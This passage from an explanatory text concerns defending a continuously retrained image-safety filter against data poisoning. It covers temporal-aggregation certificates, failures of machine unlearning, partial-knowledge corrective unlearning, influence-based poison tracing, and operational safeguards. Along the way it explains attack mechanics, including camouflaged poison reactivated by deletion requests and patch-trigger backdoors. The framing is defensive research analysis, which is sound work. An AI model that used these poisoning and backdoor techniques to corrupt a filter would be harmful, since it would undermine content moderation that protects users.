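Earliness measures how long ago the attack began, and duration measures how long it lasted. The number of photos appears in neither formula.

Temporal aggregation is a defence that trains one model per period on the data from the last n periods, then takes a majority vote of the latest k models. Suppose an image site trains a model on each week's uploads alone (n = 1) and uses the latest 12 models (k = 12). For one picture, the models from weeks 2 and 11 vote "safe" and the other ten vote "unsafe". A tie would count as unsafe.

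If the attack began in week 8 or later, the models from weeks 1 to 7 are clean, and they vote six to one for "unsafe". Even if the attacker controls all five later models, the result is a 6–6 tie and the site rejects the picture. An attack that began a week earlier could win 7–5. The verdict is therefore certified for an earliness of up to five weeks.

To certify duration, the operator has to consider every block of consecutive weeks. An attack lasting four weeks can turn at most four "unsafe" votes into "safe" ones, which again gives a 6–6 tie. A five-week attack could change the result, so the certified limit is four weeks.

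| Attack, as seen at the end of week 12 | Earliness | Duration | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 poison photos uploaded in weeks 10 to 12 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Poison and camouflage uploaded in week 6, camouflage deleted in week 12 | 7 | 1 | Yes, by duration |
| One poison photo uploaded every week | 12 | 12 | No |
| Honest users persuaded in week 12 to delete photos from weeks 2 to 9 | 11 | 8 | No |

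The camouflage attack has a short duration even though the attacker waited six weeks to trigger it, because the date of the deletion request doesn't count. Under the same rule, the last attack looks long even though the attacker needed only one week to carry it out, because the withdrawn photos came from eight different weeks and so affect eight models.

Training each model on n weeks of data, rather than one, shortens the longest attack that the defence can certify against. An attack lasting τ weeks can affect τ + n − 1 models, so with n = 3 a four-week attack can affect six. Wang and Feizi point out that, when n is small, temporal aggregation also gives a certificate based on the number of poison photos. In the example, this certificate covers up to four photos, so neither certificate covers an attacker who uploads one photo a week for five weeks.

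Wang and Feizi simulated monthly updates with 191,939 headlines that HuffPost, a news website, published from 2012 to 2017. Models trained on earlier headlines predicted the section of each headline from the last 35 months. When 24 models, each trained on one month of data, voted on the section, a sizable share of predictions were certified against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

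That share has to be judged against the best single model's accuracy, which was only 54.09%. The task has 41 sections, and the news changes quickly. Training on the latest 12 months instead of the latest month lowered accuracy on world news from 59.00% to 25.56%, but raised it on travel headlines from 52.30% to 62.26%. The simulation was also easier than real use would have been, because all the models used features from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, after the last headline appeared. The certificate assumes that this shared component is clean, and poison in it could affect every vote at once.

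Temporal aggregation takes little compute if nobody deletes anything, because the operator trains one new model per period and reuses the others. After a deletion request, the operator must either retrain up to n old models or let the deleted data influence predictions until the last model trained on it drops out of the vote.

### Removing poison that the operator has found

Certificates don't help once an attack exceeds their limits. The operator then has to repair the filter, and unlearning seems the obvious way to do that if someone has identified the poisoned data.

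Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight approximate methods every advantage. Each method received the complete list of poison points and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. None of the eight removed all the kinds of poison in the tests. These are some of the results for an indiscriminate attack with 1,250 poison images on CIFAR-10:

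| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 69.62% |
| Fine-tuned on the remaining data | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 84.15% |
| Last layers fine-tuned on the remaining data | 63.80% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% |
| Fully retrained without the poison | 89.24% |

By these figures, SCRUB recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poison, although Pawelczyk and colleagues describe it as failing completely. The results for targeted poison support their conclusion better. Fine-tuning on the remaining data nearly repaired the damage from indiscriminate poison but typically failed against gradient-matching poison, the kind that Di and colleagues hide with camouflage. The model still misclassified the attacker's chosen picture, even though its general accuracy looked healthy.

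One of their explanations is that poison moves the parameters in a direction that clean data hardly affects. The linear filter from earlier sections shows this if we leave out the penalty on large parameters. The clean photos are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so training on them changes only θ₁, while the poison at (0, 3) changed only θ₂. More training on clean photos therefore never undoes the poison's effect, and the operator has to use the poison photo itself to reverse it. Pawelczyk and colleagues found the same pattern in a linear regression task, which makes the explanation plausible for deep networks but doesn't confirm it.

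Pawelczyk and colleagues also propose a way to check whether unlearning worked. The operator adds random noise to some training images and records it. After unlearning those images, the operator measures how strongly the model's gradients on the original images correlate with the recorded noise. If the unlearning was complete, the recorded noise should correlate no more strongly than freshly drawn noise. This test needs only one training run, and it detected leftover influence in models that had passed a standard membership inference test. An operator could include such noised images in each week's data to monitor a long series of deletions, although Pawelczyk and colleagues tested only a single round.

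*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that their success depends heavily on the type of poison and the setting. For language models, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that an unlearning method protects only against the class of attacker used to test it.

### When the operator has found only some of it

Operators will rarely have a complete list of the poisoned data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) added a simple backdoor trigger, a small white patch, to 500 CIFAR-10 training images and identified a random fraction of them to the operator. Retraining from scratch without the identified images did not help until the operator knew at least 80% of the poisoned ones. So about 100 missed images, or 0.2% of the training set, could keep the backdoor working.

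That threshold is a concern for a site that keeps accepting uploads, because even if the operator finds and removes all 500 images, the attacker may be able to restore the backdoor with about 100 new ones. This is an inference, since Goel and colleagues studied one clean-up and no further uploads.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) did much better. It shrinks the parameters that matter far more for the known poison than for the rest of the data. It doesn't retrain on the remaining photos, so the poison hidden among them can't reintroduce the backdoor. SSD removed the backdoor when the operator knew only 10% of the poison, but it reduced accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by an average of 8.94 percentage points. Schoepf later modified SSD and reports an average accuracy loss of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the original.

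SSD failed completely in another test by Goel and colleagues, in which half the cats had the label "dog" and half the dogs had the label "cat". A backdoor depends heavily on a few parameters, some of them hundreds of times more important for the poison than for other data. The confusion between cats and dogs was spread more evenly over the network, so SSD had no small set of parameters to shrink. An attacker who knows that the operator uses SSD would presumably try to spread a backdoor out in the same way. Goel and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work.

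### Tracing the poison from one wrong verdict

An operator may know about a misclassified picture without having identified any of the poisoned training images. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses one such picture to estimate how much each training image contributed to the error. It then blurs, rotates or recolours the picture, gives it a random label, and estimates again. The influence of poison images tends to collapse under these changes, while that of clean images shows no consistent trend. The method therefore treats an image as poison if its influence drops sharply under nearly all the changes. The operator removes all such images and retrains.

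Li and colleagues tested Δ-Influence and other methods against three kinds of poison on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Δ-Influence reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six cases, while the next best methods did so in three. But only 2.1% to 37.3% of the images it flagged were poison. For gradient-matching poison on CIFAR-10, it found 97 of the 500 poison images. Its precision there was 3.3%, so it must have flagged about 2,900 images, nearly all of them clean.

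Removing that set still cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, with an accuracy of 91.0%. Removing only the 403 poison images that the method had missed left the attack fully successful. Li and colleagues conclude that a few poison images cause nearly all of the attack's effect. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because the first set also contained about 2,800 clean images. Removing clean images that resemble the target could also have weakened the attack.

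In the Δ-Influence experiments, fine-tuning on the data left after removing the flagged images worked about as well as full retraining. This is hard to reconcile with Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding that such fine-tuning typically fails against targeted poison, even with a perfect list of the poisoned examples. The two teams may have used different amounts of fine-tuning, or Δ-Influence's extra deletions may have helped. Until someone explains the difference, full retraining is the safer choice for a known targeted attack.

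Tracing is more precise when it starts from more misclassified pictures. On Imagenette with the patch backdoor, precision rose from 49.0% with one picture to 67.2% with ten. Starting from a known poison image instead worked poorly. When Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the gradient-matching attack still succeeded 100% of the time. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) similarly combines influence estimates with unlearning in models that summarise text.

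Continuous updating complicates tracing in ways these experiments didn't cover. While camouflage is suppressing the poison, the filter's output is correct, so there is no error to trace. If the operator trains incrementally and the attacker has already deleted the poison, the model's parameters may retain its effect even though the images are gone from the database. An attacker who causes repeated alarms could also make the operator discard thousands of legitimate photos each time.

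### Precautions in daily operation

Operators can also check requests, test each new filter, keep old filters and hold back new uploads. Support for these precautions comes mainly from reasoning, not from experiments with attackers who act over many rounds.

An ownership check accepts a deletion request only from the account that uploaded the photo. Combined with a check that the photo was in the training set, it blocks requests to delete invented photos or a stranger's photos. It can't block camouflage attacks, because the attacker uploaded the photos being deleted and the operator did train on them. The ownership check also needs exceptions, because the right to erasure belongs to the person whose data it is, and someone who appears in another user's photo may have a valid claim to its removal.

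Testing overall accuracy before release can catch a collapse in performance but will usually miss a targeted attack. The attacker's picture probably isn't in the test set, and even if it were, misclassifying one photo out of 10,000 would change accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, while sampling error at 90% accuracy is about 0.3 points. A more useful test would compare how the old and new filters classify pictures an attacker might want to get through, such as known unsafe images of public figures. A person would then examine every change.

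Ordinary retraining makes this comparison noisy, because a new random seed can change some verdicts even when the data stays the same. Levine and Feizi's method avoids this noise because a vote can change only if its shard changed. The operator can therefore trace a new verdict to the additions and deletions in particular shards. Nobody appears to have proposed the method for this purpose, and its value for finding attackers is untested.

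If a bad filter is deployed, the operator can restore last month's version within minutes. But at 300 deletions a week, going back four weeks also restores the influence of 1,200 photos that users have since asked to have deleted. Old copies also help anyone who obtains them to compare versions and infer things about the people still in the data.

The operator could instead take last month's dataset, remove everything that users have deleted since, and retrain. This may not stop a camouflage attack, because last month's filter was safe only while the camouflage was in the data, and removing it again reactivates the poison. The operator has to go back to a date before the poison arrived, or find the poison and remove it too. Both options require a log of the update sequence, and that log must not keep the photos that people asked the site to delete.

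Holding new uploads back for a few weeks before training on them gives moderators and automatic detectors more time to check them. It also lets detectors compare more photos, which helps because photos that look harmless one at a time may look suspicious as a group. Wang and Feizi suggest that their defence could also give detectors more time, by forcing attackers to keep going for longer, but they don't test it with a detector. However, holding uploads back makes the filter slower to learn about new kinds of unsafe photo, and the world news results suggest that stale data can hurt performance when the subject changes quickly.

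Delaying uploads also doesn't slow an attack that is already in place. Once the poison and camouflage have passed through quarantine, the attacker only needs to request deletion of the camouflage, and the operator can't legally put off that request for long.
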